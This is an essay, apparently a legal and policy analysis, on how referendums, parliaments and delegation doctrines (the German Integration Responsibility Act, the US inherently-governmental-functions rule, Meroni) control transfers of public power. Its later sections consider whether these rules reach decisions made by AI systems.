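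Simpler questions seem to help voters, but limiting each question to one subject is not enough. In October 2011 the Irish voted on two single-subject proposals on the same day, one to cut judges' pay and the other to give parliament stronger powers of inquiry. Only the proposal on pay was easy to picture. Some 71 per cent said they understood it, and it passed with 80 per cent of the vote. Voters rejected the proposal on inquiries, and 38 per cent of those who voted No did so because they did not understand it, according to The Journal.

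A government usually cannot ask voters about a treaty one article at a time, because its partners have agreed to a package. Denmark has come close by holding separate votes on exemptions it negotiated after rejecting the Maastricht Treaty. In 2000, 53.2 per cent voted against adopting the euro. In 2015, 53.1 per cent voted to keep an exemption from European justice and policing rules, but in 2022, 66.9 per cent voted to give up the defence exemption. Separate votes let Danes accept one transfer and refuse the others, which a single vote on the whole treaty would not have allowed.

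Second votes give people time to learn and governments a reason to offer concessions. After the second vote on Nice, Hennessy reported in *Grounds for hope but none for complacency in survey* that voters had learned a lot about the treaty, though their knowledge of the European Union remained patchy. Critics object that governments ask again only after a No. This objection is serious if nothing has changed between the votes, since the second then tests voters' endurance. It has less force where the No won concessions, as in Ireland in 2009 and Denmark in 1993. But a country that votes Yes by mistake rarely gets a second vote, and a mistaken Yes is worse than a mistaken No when powers are being transferred.

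### Trust in the government, or a decision on the transfer?

In *Uncorking the Bottle* (1994), Mark Franklin, Michael Marsh and Lauren McLaren argued that votes on European treaties largely reflect how popular the government is. On this view, Danes approved Maastricht in 1993 partly because a new, more popular government was asking. If so, a referendum is a poor safeguard, because a popular government could win approval for almost any transfer, while an unpopular one could win none. The political scientist Palle Svensson replied that Danish voters had held firm views on European integration for years and voted on that basis.

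The Irish evidence mostly supports Svensson's side. *‘Second-order’ versus ‘issue-voting’ effects in EU referendums* compared the two explanations for both votes on Nice. Attitudes to Europe explained the results better than views of the parties and the government, especially in 2002, when the campaign was more intense. After the first Lisbon vote, only 6 per cent of No voters gave a lack of confidence in the government as their main reason. By the second, in October 2009, the economic crisis and the plan to rescue the banks had made the government deeply unpopular, but the treaty still won two thirds of the vote.

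The crisis may have convinced people that Ireland needed the European Union, whatever they thought of their ministers. Elkink, Quinlan and Sinnott found that people voted in 2009 according to their attitudes to the European project, not how well they understood the issues. Voters can therefore make a choice about Europe without mastering a treaty, but events unrelated to the treaty can change that choice.

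Referendums slow transfers down. Governments had hoped to bring the Lisbon Treaty into force in January 2009, but it took effect that December. In the meantime, Ireland's government had to find out what its voters feared and obtain written assurances from the other states. Ireland's parliament, where nearly all the large parties supported the treaty, would probably not have demanded as much.

It is less clear how much legitimacy a referendum adds. People who lose a fair vote may accept the result more readily than a decision made without them, but turnout matters. In June 2001, 18.5 per cent of the Irish electorate voted No to Nice, enough to delay a treaty for fifteen countries. A Yes from so few would not have been a convincing mandate either. On balance, the case for referendums is good for large transfers that attract public attention, but weaker for obscure ones, where turnout is likely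 to be low and voters have little to go on besides their trust in the government.

### A question that voters can answer

The Referendum Commission's polls give some idea of which parts of a treaty people can follow. In June 2008, 68 per cent of voters had heard that Ireland would not always have a member of the European Commission, and 84 per cent of those, or about 57 per cent of all voters, said they understood the change. By the same calculation, only 28 per cent said they understood the new legal status of the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. At a press conference eight days before the vote, a journalist asked the Referendum Commission's chairman, a High Court judge, to explain a change to "arrangements for the control of implementing powers", and he paused and said he would come back with an answer.

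A voter can decide whether other countries should be able to outvote hers, or whether she wants an international court to rule on Irish patents, without knowing how governments supervise implementing powers. These are questions about who should hold power, and expertise in treaty law gives nobody a better claim to answer them. She can also say whether the country should be able to take the power back. People who can read the treaty closely should judge whether its text would have these effects and whether the right to leave would work in practice. The same division between voters and experts would apply to a vote on letting an AI system decide benefit claims.

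The two kinds of question are not completely separate. A voter who wrongly believes that a treaty introduces conscription is answering a question of principle that the treaty does not raise. A clear ballot question therefore helps only if voters trust somebody to tell them what the treaty does. The 2009 guarantees on neutrality, tax and abortion partly met this need. They did not change the treaty's text, but they gave voters who could not interpret it a written promise from every member government about what the treaty did not do.

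## How parliaments control powers that grow after transfer

The powers a treaty transfers can grow after voters and parliaments approve it. The Treaty of Lisbon let governments give up national vetoes and rewrite parts of the treaty without negotiating a new one. An Irish voter who understood every article at the October 2009 referendum could not have known which of these options governments would use. Germany, the United Kingdom and Norway have used very different rules to try to control this growth.

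### Why the treaty stood and the statute fell

The German rules come from the second headnote (an opening summary of a main ruling) of the Federal Constitutional Court's Lisbon judgment. The court held that where a treaty can change without ratification, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat share responsibility for the changes with the government. Under paragraph 413, they may not discharge this "integration responsibility" by consenting in the abstract to changes that nobody has drafted yet.

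A German minister can block most such changes because they need unanimity, but the court said in paragraph 318 that ministers may not always realise how much they are giving up. For example, a minister might vote to let certain environmental measures be decided by qualified majority because she wants a particular measure to pass. Some years later, the other states could use the same rule to restrict Germany's choice of energy sources, and her successor would have no veto.

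The treaty survived because nothing in it prevented Germany from controlling how its own representative voted. The gap was in German law, so parliament could close it without asking 26 other states to renegotiate. The original German statute relied largely on a right the treaty gives national parliaments. When governments want to give up vetoes under the general bridging clause, any national parliament can stop them by objecting within six months.

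The court held that a right to object is not an adequate substitute for ratification, and that parliament's silence cannot count as consent. A parliament that must object to keep a power can lose it by missing a deadline, which cannot happen if the transfer needs its approval. The statute was also defective because in some fields it let the Bundestag object only if the Bundesrat did not oppose the objection. All eight judges agreed on the outcome, and seven agreed on the reasons.

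In *The Lisbon Case*, Wohlfahrt notes that the ruling seems to conflict with the treaty, which gives national parliaments only a right to object. He considers the problem minor because a country as populous as Germany will usually want to use the bridging clauses. A better answer is that the treaty covers only what a parliament can do to the European decision, while German law determines how a German minister may vote on it.

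### The Integration Responsibility Act

Parliament replaced the statute within three months. The new one dates from 22 September 2009, according to the Bundestag's *Unionsvorlagen* (2026), and Germany ratified the treaty three days later. The new statute's official English version, the Bundestag's *Responsibility for Integration Act*, sets out a procedure for each way the Union's powers can grow.

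| Procedure | What it allows | Who must approve, and how | Before which step | Without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified revision | Governments amend the treaty's rules on internal policies, without adding competences | Bundestag and Bundesrat, by a law under Article 23(1) | Germany's approval of a decision that the European Council has already taken | The amendment cannot enter into force |
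| General bridging clause, and the one for family law | Majority voting replaces unanimity, or the ordinary legislative procedure replaces a special one | Bundestag and Bundesrat, by a law under Article 23(1) | The vote in the European Council or the Council | Germany's representative must vote no |
| Other special bridging clauses | The same changes in named fields, such as labour law or the environment | The Bundestag, by a decision; also the Bundesrat where the matter affects the Länder | The vote in the European Council or the Council | Germany's representative must vote no |
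| Flexibility clause | The Union acts towards a treaty objective without a specific power to do so | Bundestag and Bundesrat, by a law under Article 23(1) | The vote in the Council | Germany's representative must vote no |
| Emergency brake | A state suspends a draft law that threatens its social security or criminal justice system | The Bundestag, by an instruction; in matters that mainly concern the Länder, the Bundesrat can also give one | Adoption of the draft law | The draft law proceeds |

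A law under Article 23(1) takes longer than a Bundestag decision and sometimes needs two thirds of both chambers. The court accepted a Bundestag decision for most special bridging clauses because the treaty names the fields they cover, so parliament could see in 2009 what it might lose. It required a law for simplified revision because that procedure covers 172 articles and almost nobody could predict how governments would amend them.

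The Act forbids Germany's representative to abstain without parliament's approval. Under European rules an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision, so a minister could otherwise let a veto be abolished by abstaining, and then tell the Bundestag that she had not voted for it.

The Act requires approval twice for a common European defence. The Bundestag must decide before the European Council votes, and parliament must then pass a law before Germany can accept the result.

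The emergency brake has the opposite default, since the European law goes ahead if parliament says nothing. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the government may pull the brake only on parliament's instructions, and the Act obliges it to do so when instructed. The different default is reasonable because the Union already has the power to make these laws. If every criminal law measure needed the Bundestag's prior consent, Germany would in effect have taken that power back.

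The Act's strictness worried supporters of European integration. Pernice (2011), in *Motor or Brake for European Policies?*, asked whether Germany could continue to drive integration when its ministers needed prior authorisation, sometimes through a full ratification law. He had defended the treaty before the court as the Bundestag's representative. Because bridging clauses need unanimity, the German parliament could block a change that every other member state wanted by not acting. He reported that other states' ambassadors in Berlin had asked about this too.

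### What parliament has used it for

Germany has had little to block so far. Simplified revision has produced one amendment, a 2011 paragraph that allowed the euro countries to set up the European Stability Mechanism. The Bundestag approved it in June 2012. Parliament has also passed laws approving the Union's revenue rules, including those behind the pandemic recovery fund in 2021, and changes to European electoral law in 2023.

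The court required a law for use of the flexibility clause because the clause could reach almost every field of European policy. In practice, the Union has mostly used it for routine administrative matters, but each has gone through the procedure designed for a large expansion of power. German legislators have passed laws authorising their government to agree to an electronic edition of the Union's Official Journal, the storage of its historical archives in Florence, and a work programme for its Fundamental Rights Agency.

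By the mid-2020s, the EU had still not used the bridging clauses, which caused much of the argument in 2009. The European Commission proposed in 2018 and 2019 that governments give up vetoes in parts of foreign policy, taxation and social policy, but the governments did not agree. No government had used the emergency brake either. Pernice's fear has therefore not come true, though this is little evidence of how the Bundestag would behave if the other governments did agree.

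### Time and information

Parliamentary approval is a weak check if members do not know what they are approving. The Act requires the government to inform parliament comprehensively and as early as possible. Within two weeks of forwarding a proposal, the government must explain how it would affect the treaties and whether parliament needs to pass a law. The period can be shorter in urgent cases and longer in complicated ones.

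After the first year, *Bundestag und Europapolitik nach Lissabon* (2010), by a former adviser on Europe to the Social Democrats in the Bundestag, called the record mixed. Members were taking a greater interest in European policy but had little chance to influence the largest European decisions of that year. The cabinet adopted a bill on emergency loans for Greece on Monday, 3 May 2010, and the Bundestag passed it that Friday, with guarantees of up to €22.4 billion. Members could only accept or reject terms that governments had already negotiated. The Integration Responsibility Act did not apply, because the governments lent the money themselves and did not use any of the treaty clauses it covers.

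The Federal Constitutional Court strengthened parliament's position in two 2012 rulings. In February it rejected most of an arrangement under which nine members would have taken urgent decisions about the euro rescue fund on behalf of the whole Bundestag. In June it held that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights by withholding early drafts of the treaty on the European Stability Mechanism from members who were trying to influence it.

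Parliament then rewrote the general law on its cooperation with the government in European matters. The government must now inform the Bundestag of all European Union matters as early as possible, comprehensively, continuously and, as a rule, in writing (Schröder 2013, *Das novellierte EUZBBG*). The law does not exhaustively define these matters, which makes it harder for a government to avoid the duty by choosing an unusual legal form.

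These rules have given members much better access to documents, but cannot ensure that they have enough time to consider them when a market crisis or a summit sets the date of a vote. On the evening of 29 June 2012, the Bundestag voted on the European Stability Mechanism, hours after a summit at which the euro countries had agreed to expand how the fund could help banks. Members had known the treaty's text for months, but had less than a day to consider whether the summit had changed its meaning.

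### The British referendum lock

In its Lisbon judgment, the German court cited a British statute of 2008 as a comparable form of control because it required parliament's approval before ministers could agree to use a bridging clause. The European Union Act 2011, which its supporters called a referendum lock, went much further by giving British voters the final decision on a long list of changes.

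The Act listed thirteen kinds of treaty change that would trigger a referendum. Most extended the Union's objectives or competences, and others removed vetoes or emergency brakes. A separate list covered decisions governments could take under the existing treaties, such as adopting the euro, joining a common defence or using most of the bridging clauses. Smaller steps needed only an Act of Parliament or a vote in both houses.

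If the governments had agreed to let the Union regulate hospital staffing, a British minister would have had to tell parliament within two months whether the change fell within the list, and why. Anyone who disagreed could have asked a court to review that statement. Before the government could ratify the change, parliament would have had to approve it by an Act, and a majority of those voting in a referendum would have had to support it. The House of Lords wanted referendum results to bind only if at least 40 per cent of the electorate voted, but the House of Commons refused.

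The list mostly defined changes by kind, regardless of size. A minister could avoid a referendum by declaring a change insignificant only if the change gave a European body power to impose obligations or sanctions on the United Kingdom. Any extension of competence, however small, needed a referendum. Critics thought this absurd because few people would turn out to vote on a minor adjustment to the Union's powers over tourism, for example. The drafters answered that an exemption for small changes would encourage ministers to call every change small.

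No referendum ever took place under the Act. The 2011 treaty amendment for the European Stability Mechanism was exempt because it applied only to euro countries, and treaties admitting new member states were also exempt. When the British prime minister, David Cameron, refused in December 2011 to support a treaty change on budget discipline, most of the other governments signed a separate treaty without the United Kingdom. In 2016 the British voted to leave the Union in a referendum held under a different statute, and in 2018 parliament repealed the 2011 Act.

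No British government agreed to anything that would have triggered the lock, but this is weak evidence that the lock deterred them, because after the difficulties with Lisbon most other governments also wanted to avoid treaty changes. A later parliament could also have repealed the Act, or exempted a particular treaty from it, by simple majority. The lock would have made it politically harder to transfer a power without the voters' consent, but not legally impossible.

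### Norway's small transfers

Norway is outside the European Union but takes part in its internal market through the agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA). The Union keeps changing its market law, and Norway is expected to adopt the changes, some of which give new decision-making powers to European bodies. Under the unwritten exception for minor transfers, the Storting can approve such transfers by simple majority if they are "slightly intrusive".

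The exception has developed through practice since the mid-twentieth century, and for decades no court ruled on its limits. Lawyers in the Ministry of Justice advised the government on which transfers qualified, and the Storting usually followed their advice. The Storting still applied the stricter three-quarters rule in 2016, to an agreement that gave the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors Norway's compliance with the EEA agreement, new powers over financial markets.

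Norway's parliament, the Storting, used a rare constitutional power to ask the Supreme Court whether a simple majority could approve a package of European railway laws. The laws allowed the Union's railway agency to certify that trains and railway companies met common safety rules. Its certificates would apply in Norway, although Norway has no vote in the agency. In March 2021 the Court advised that a simple majority was enough. It accepted that long practice had established an exception allowing some transfers by simple majority, and it examined, among other things, the nature and extent of the power and the political and social interests it affected. An agency has fairly little room for political choice when it decides whether a locomotive meets technical standards.

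Electricity was more controversial. In March 2018 the Storting had approved the Union's third energy package by 72 votes to 43. The package connected Norway to ACER, a European agency that can settle disputes between national energy regulators, such as those over the use of cross-border cables. For Norway, ACER only prepares a draft. The EFTA Surveillance Authority adopts a decision based on it, and a Norwegian regulator independent of the government has to carry it out. Opponents feared that closer ties to the European market would raise electricity prices at home and weaken political control over Norway's hydropower.

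The choice of procedure decided the outcome. A three-quarters majority of the 115 votes cast would have required 87, so the package fell 15 votes short. The 43 opponents could have blocked it even if all 169 members had attended and every absent member had voted yes, because it would then have received 126 votes and needed 127.

Nei til EU ("No to the EU"), a campaign organisation, sued the state. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it could bring the case, and in October 2023 held that the transfer was slightly intrusive and that the Storting had followed the right procedure. Norwegian courts traditionally give weight to the Storting's view when they interpret constitutional rules about how it works. This respect between institutions is understandable, but it lets the majority that benefits from the exception influence how wide the exception is.

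### Whether small transfers add up

After the railway and energy cases, critics complained more broadly that the many slightly intrusive transfers Norway has approved under the EEA agreement may together amount to one that would have needed a three-quarters majority if a government had proposed it all at once. By default, the Supreme Court assesses each transfer separately. It can consider earlier transfers if they are closely connected with the new one, but it has not required a running total of all the powers Norway has transferred.

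There are good reasons for its caution. There is no common unit for adding power over locomotives to power over electricity cables. A running total would also eventually reach the limit, and then every trivial update would need three quarters of the votes. A quarter of the Storting could block a new form for railway certificates because earlier parliaments had transferred powers over energy and finance. Refusing the latest small transfer would not reverse any of the earlier ones.

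Other fields of law have dealt with the same problem without a running total. European merger law treats two or more deals between the same parties within two years as one, so that a company can't avoid review by buying a competitor in pieces. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting peat extraction and other projects below a fixed size from environmental assessment without considering their combined effect. Norway could similarly group all transfers made to the same body, or in the same field, within a set number of years. The Storting would then decide whether the group as a whole was slightly intrusive, without having to measure unrelated powers against each other.

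Such a rule would probably have made little difference to the railway package, but it could matter for energy, where the Union continues to legislate. In January 2025 the Centre Party left Norway's coalition government over three further European energy directives. Its departure shows that voters and parties can notice a small step when the subject is already contentious, but they are much less likely to notice one in a field that few people follow.

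The three countries are vulnerable to slicing in different degrees. A Norwegian government gains most from it, because each slice can avoid the higher threshold. A British government would have gained very little under the British Act, since even a small extension of competence required a referendum, but voters might have faced a series of ballots on matters that hardly interested them. In Germany, the Integration Responsibility Act requires parliament to approve each step, whatever its size. A government could still avoid the two-thirds requirement by dividing a transfer so that no single part changed the content of the Basic Law. The Bundestag may also read each measure less carefully after approving many harmless ones.

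The German ruling on the patent court suggests a partial remedy. It lets an ordinary majority approve a later step if an earlier statute, passed by two-thirds, already describes that step in enough detail. Parliament then holds the two-thirds vote while it can still prevent the transfer, rather than after most of the power has gone. This requires someone to describe in advance how far the power may grow, which is difficult for a treaty and may be harder still for an AI system that its supplier updates several times a year.

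## Public functions that may not be contracted out

The rules on treaties do not apply when a government buys an AI system, but many countries restrict which public tasks a government may hand to an outside company or agency. The most detailed restriction is in US law, which reserves "inherently governmental functions" for government employees. It defines these as tasks too closely tied to the public interest for anyone else to perform.

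### The American definition

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act, defines inherently governmental functions but does not ban any contract. It requires agencies to list the work their employees do that is not inherently governmental. Circular A-76, an instruction from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set up competitions between companies and government staff for such work. Its 2003 version required government personnel to perform inherently governmental activities and subjected commercial ones to "the forces of competition", according to the summary in *Subpart 7.3* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing. Another part of the regulation bans contracting out inherently governmental functions.

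These texts defined the term slightly differently, and in 2008 Congress asked OMB for a single definition. OMB kept the FAIR Act's wording and added two tests (Congressional Research Service, *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, 2014). The tests are in the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), which instructs agencies on how to apply the rule.

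A function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. This includes applying government authority with discretion, which is an official's freedom to choose between lawful decisions. It also includes making value judgments, such as who is entitled to a payment, and interpreting the law in a way that significantly affects a private person's life, liberty or property. Gathering information, giving advice, running a cafeteria and delivering the mail normally fall outside the definition.

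When neither a statute nor the official list settles whether work may be contracted out, agencies apply the two tests, and government employees must perform any function that meets either one. A function meets the first test if it exercises sovereign power, such as arresting someone or sentencing an offender to prison, even where the law leaves little choice. It meets the second, which concerns discretion, if performing it commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, unless existing rules set a range of acceptable decisions and officials meaningfully oversee the result.

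For example, an agency may hire a company to process flood relief claims if the agency has fixed a payment for each kind of damage and its staff can overrule the company. But if the only rule is that help should go to "deserving" households, a government employee would have to process the claims, because a company doing so would be deciding what the government owes to whom.

The list of reserved functions includes criminal investigations, military command, foreign policy and the hiring of federal staff. A second list covers work "closely associated" with them, which contractors may do under closer supervision. The two lists often divide a single task:

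| Matter | Reserved for government employees | Open to contractors under closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Determining their content and application | Supporting their development under specific policy direction |
| Government contracts | Awarding and terminating them | Drafting the description of the work; evaluating bids on technical grounds |
| Requests for government documents | Approving the response, unless it is routine | Preparing the response |
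| Budget | Determining policy and strategy | Modelling workloads; studying efficiency |
| A contractor's performance | Making the final assessment | Collecting information and recommending a rating |

About 30,000 people sent the Office of Federal Procurement Policy a form letter asking it to reserve work closely associated with inherently governmental functions for federal employees too. The office refused because agencies would lose access to outside expertise, but it told them to give "special consideration" to using their own staff for that work.

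### Keeping real control

The division only works if the employee who approves a contractor's draft could have rejected it. Otherwise the contractor is performing the reserved function, even if the employee signs the draft. The policy letter calls an approval a "rubber stamp" if the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot judge the draft or consider alternatives. It also forbids arrangements in which the contractor's work is so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision.

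To prevent this, agencies must specify in the contract which decisions the contractor may make, and keep enough trained employees to evaluate its work independently throughout the contract. They must also consider whether time pressure would make approval meaningless. For functions critical to its mission, an agency must be able to continue the work with its own staff or another company if the contractor fails. An agency that has lost control of a reserved function must strengthen its supervision or, if that is not enough, hire people and take the work back.

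Some commenters on the draft proposed another test, which would have reserved a function whenever outsiders performing it could create serious risks because the government would find them hard to control. The Office rejected this test because it expected it to cause confusion and identify much the same functions as the two it adopted. That was reasonable for human contractors, but the rejected test would have suited AI systems better than the other two, because it depends on whether the government can control whoever or whatever does the work.

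### What the procurement overhaul left in force

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The council responsible for the regulation issued a shorter model text, which almost all agencies adopted as a deviation from the official version, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The official version still had the older wording in March 2026 (*7.503 Policy*, 2026).

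The model text, *FAR Overhaul*, still forbids agencies to contract out inherently governmental functions and requires them to determine in writing that a planned contract includes none. It also keeps 20 examples of such functions. It drops the subpart on Circular A-76, but that subpart had little practical effect because Congress had blocked new competitions between agencies and contractors since about 2009.

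One small change could matter more. The comparison in Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025) shows that the old text gave "determining the content and application of regulations" as an example of setting agency policy, while the new text mentions only their application. A contractor still may not decide what a regulation says, because the examples are not exhaustive and the policy letter explicitly names the content of regulations. But an official who consults only the new text will no longer find content among the examples.

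In June 2026 the council proposed to make the new text permanent and to move the ban to Part 37, which covers service contracts. It called Part 37 "a logical home for this service-specific requirement". The move would matter little for human contractors, but may affect whether the ban covers AI.

### How the rule fails in practice

People outside the government can do little to enforce the rule. By its own terms, the policy letter creates no right enforceable in court. The FAIR Act lets companies and federal employees' unions challenge an agency's list of commercial activities, but not an ordinary citizen like Crotty, who brought the Irish case. The agency head or an official responsible for the agency's requirements makes the written determination, so the agency that wants the contract also decides whether it is allowed, although OMB may overrule the agency.

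A contract's stated subject can also conceal what the contractor does. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army obtained civilian interrogators through an existing information technology contract managed by the Interior Department. Some of them worked at Abu Ghraib prison. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, criticised the arrangement in 2005. An official who checked only the contract's stated subject would have had no reason to ask whether companies should question prisoners.

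A more common failure is that contractors prepare decisions and officials sign them. In 2007 the same auditors examined 117 descriptions of support work bought by the Department of Homeland Security. More than half involved planning, policy development or purchasing, which are closely associated with reserved functions. In the nine cases they studied in detail, none of the responsible officials had assessed the risk that contractors' judgments would influence the government's decisions.

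This is hard to prevent, because agencies often hire contractors when they lack qualified staff, so they also lack people to check the contractors' work. The rule still gives officials a reason to refuse an improper contract and auditors a standard to apply. OMB has also struggled to keep the texts consistent. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy added combat to its list of reserved functions and promised to have the regulation updated, but the regulation's list, including the 2025 version, still covers the command of troops and not combat itself.

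### Private prisons in Israel

The American rule protects the government's control over its own decisions. Israel's Supreme Court based a similar limit on the rights of the people subject to the government's power. In November 2009 it struck down a 2004 statute that allowed a company to run a prison for 800 inmates near Beersheba. The company's staff could have searched inmates and used reasonable force against them, and the company's governor could have held an inmate in isolation for up to 48 hours. State inspectors would have supervised the prison, and state officials would have conducted disciplinary hearings.

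Eight of the nine judges held that the statute violated the constitutional rights to liberty and dignity. The court's president, Dorit Beinisch, argued that imprisonment is legitimate only because the state carries it out for the public through bodies that answer to the public, while a company operates mainly for profit. In her view, an inmate held by a company therefore loses more liberty than one in a state prison with identical cells and rules, and the company violates his dignity by earning money from his punishment. She would have reached the same conclusion even if the plan had saved money and improved conditions, as the government expected.

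Judge Edmond Levy dissented because he considered the ruling premature. The prison had not opened, so nobody could show how the company would use its powers. He would have let the prison operate under state supervision before deciding whether it violated anyone's rights.

Levy's approach would be right if the only danger were bad treatment, which inspectors can observe. It does not answer Beinisch's objection, because good treatment would not show that a company was entitled to lock anyone up. But Beinisch gives no way to weigh the harm she identifies against practical benefits. An inmate in an overcrowded state prison might reasonably prefer a larger cell in a private one. The United States and Britain have used private prisons for decades, and their courts have not accepted that private management alone makes imprisonment unlawful.

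### Germany's civil servants

Article 33(4) of Germany's Basic Law reserves the regular exercise of public authority, as a rule, for public servants "who stand in a relationship of service and loyalty defined by public law". These civil servants, called *Beamte*, usually hold their posts for life and may not strike. By statute they are personally responsible for the legality of what they do and must object to orders they consider unlawful, and their tenure lets them object without risking their jobs.

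The words "as a rule" allow exceptions. In January 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a law in the state of Hesse under which companies ran secure psychiatric hospitals for offenders. A patient had complained after staff locked him in his room. The court agreed that confining him was an exercise of public authority, but found an exception justified because shared management with ordinary psychiatric hospitals helped recruit and train staff. Public bodies owned the companies, and the state could give them instructions. The court added that saving money could not by itself justify an exception.

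This is more flexible than the Israeli ruling and probably more useful to governments, since it specifies what they must show. It also leaves them more room to decide who may use force. But German courts can apply similar limits strictly even to minor matters. In January 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt overturned a parking fine because a private company's employee, leased to the city, had recorded the offence.

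### The Meroni doctrine

The European Union's rule limits how much discretion an outside body can be given. It comes from a 1958 case brought by Meroni, an Italian steelmaker. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, ran a scheme that made steel companies share the extra cost of imported scrap, and it had left the management to two bodies organised under Belgian private law. Meroni challenged a demand for payment and won.

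The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion wide enough to let that body make economic policy. The body's choices would then replace the institution's own, which the court called "an actual transfer of responsibility". The High Authority, the institution in this case, also had to subject the delegated powers to the same conditions as its own decisions, such as the duties to give reasons and to accept judicial review.

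The court loosened this rule in January 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share's price will fall. The agency could act only if markets were under threat across borders and national authorities had not responded adequately. It also had to consult other bodies and review any ban at least every three months. The court held that these conditions limited the agency's discretion enough, although deciding whether a market is under threat requires judgment. This discretion was easier to accept because the agency was a public body created by the Union's legislature, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*.

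The doctrine still affects who must take responsibility for a decision. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, decided overnight to sell Spain's Banco Popular to a competitor for one euro, and the Commission endorsed the plan the same morning. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the plan had legal effect only because of this endorsement, so anyone challenging the plan had to sue the Commission. The Commission's staff had followed the preparations, so the endorsement may have been more than a formality, but the Commission hardly had time to work out a different plan.

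### Whether the rules reach software

The FAIR Act defines inherently governmental functions as those requiring "performance by Federal Government employees". Read literally, this would exclude an AI system, whoever built it, because software is not an employee. But the procurement regulation forbids only the use of contracts to perform these functions. If an agency's own engineers built a system that decided visa applications, there might be no contract to forbid. If the agency licensed the system from a company, the company could argue that it had supplied a tool and that the agency's staff had performed the function.

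The ban also applies only to contracts for services, so it may not cover a software licence, which could count as the purchase of a product. The proposed move to Part 37 could make this easier to argue, because Wiley reports that the new text would define a service contract as one whose primary purpose is "obtaining services".

SweetREX, an AI tool that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used to review federal regulations, shows how much could escape the ban. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* reports that the tool, which relied mainly on Google's Gemini model, reviewed more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and reportedly wrote all the deregulation proposals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff at the housing department had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations, which the administration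 presumed to be correct. The Center campaigns for stronger regulation, so it is not a neutral source. But if its account is right, the procedure reversed the policy letter's standard, which requires officials to reach their own conclusions rather than simply accept a contractor's. It is much less clear that anyone broke the ban, because government staff ran the tool and officials could still reject its advice.

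The purpose of the American rule applies to software more easily than its wording does. Under the policy letter, government action should result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". An official who follows an AI system's recommendation without being able to evaluate it has not made such a judgment, whether or not a services contract is involved.

Herwig Hofmann, a professor of European law, argues in a 2021 paper on EU public law that conditions on delegation should apply when public decisions are handed to automated systems, which he calls "cyber-delegation". Under the *Meroni* test, the Commission could let software calculate a farm subsidy from fixed criteria, but could not let it decide how to balance farmers' incomes against protecting rivers. Extending the test to software is sensible because the 1958 *Meroni* ruling depended on whether the institution's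 choices or the delegate's determined the outcome, and software can replace an official's choices as easily as a private body can.

De Gregorio (2023), in *The Normative Power of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the similar term "technological delegation". He argues that machine-learning systems apply standards and also develop new ones as they learn. A surveillance system, for instance, may start to treat different behaviour as suspicious although no official has changed the rules. This would make it hard to meet *Meroni*'s requirement of clearly defined powers. However, many systems in public use stay the same until someone retrains or updates them, and an agency could require approval at that point.

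Irina Carnat raises a related concern about courts in *Addressing the Risks of Generative AI for the Judiciary* (2024). She starts from COMPAS, an American system that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and warns that judges may also rely too heavily on language models. The judge still signs the decision, but it becomes unclear who is accountable for the reasoning. She looks for a remedy more in the EU's AI Act and in training judges than in the law of delegation. Legislatures can address the problem through statutes on automated decisions without first settling whether software is a delegate.

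In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing limits on delegation do not prevent agencies from using machine learning, and that its careful use is compatible with administrative law. They argue that American courts distrust delegation to private parties because those parties may pursue their own interests, whereas an algorithm optimizes an objective that officials have set. This argument works well for a statistical model that predicts which restaurants need an inspection. It is weaker for a general-purpose language model, because the supplier has shaped how the model responds and officials may add only a page of instructions.

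In German law, a red traffic light is a binding order, yet nobody thinks that Article 33(4) of the Basic Law requires a civil servant at every junction. Officials decide in advance what the light will do, so it has no discretion. The comparison would be much weaker for an AI system that decided which families needed a social worker's visit, because that system would exercise discretion.

The Israeli ruling could be read to allow or forbid AI prison guards, depending on which part of it a court followed. If the objection to private prisons is that companies profit from them, a state could avoid it by building its own AI guards. State ownership of the software would not help if the objection is that the person using force must act for the public and be accountable to it. Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel take a view closer to the second in *The Case against Privatization* (2013). They argue that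 punishment counts as the state's own act only when the people carrying it out take part in a shared practice of deferring to the government's judgment of the public interest. An AI guard might follow instructions more reliably than a human one, but obedience alone probably would not make it a participant in that practice.

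## Legal bars on fully automated discretionary decisions

Since contracting-out rules may not cover software, several legislatures have written separate rules for automated decisions. Most let software make decisions that follow from fixed criteria, but require officials to make those that need judgment. The rules apply to fully automated decisions, which have legal effect before any human makes or meaningfully reviews them.

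### Germany and Finland

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do, and a margin of assessment when the courts largely defer to its judgment about whether a condition is met, as they do with an examiner's grade.

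Section 35a dates from 2017, and agencies have made little use of it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, give broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as examples of its use. They also point out that the section does not prevent automation of some decisions that require judgment. No simple program can weigh a vague term such as "prevailing public interest", but the term may leave an authority no choice in law, because the courts can fully review how the authority applied it. A decision that breaches the section is unlawful but usually not void, and a court may overlook the breach as an error of form. If software exercised discretion, the decision may be void from the start.

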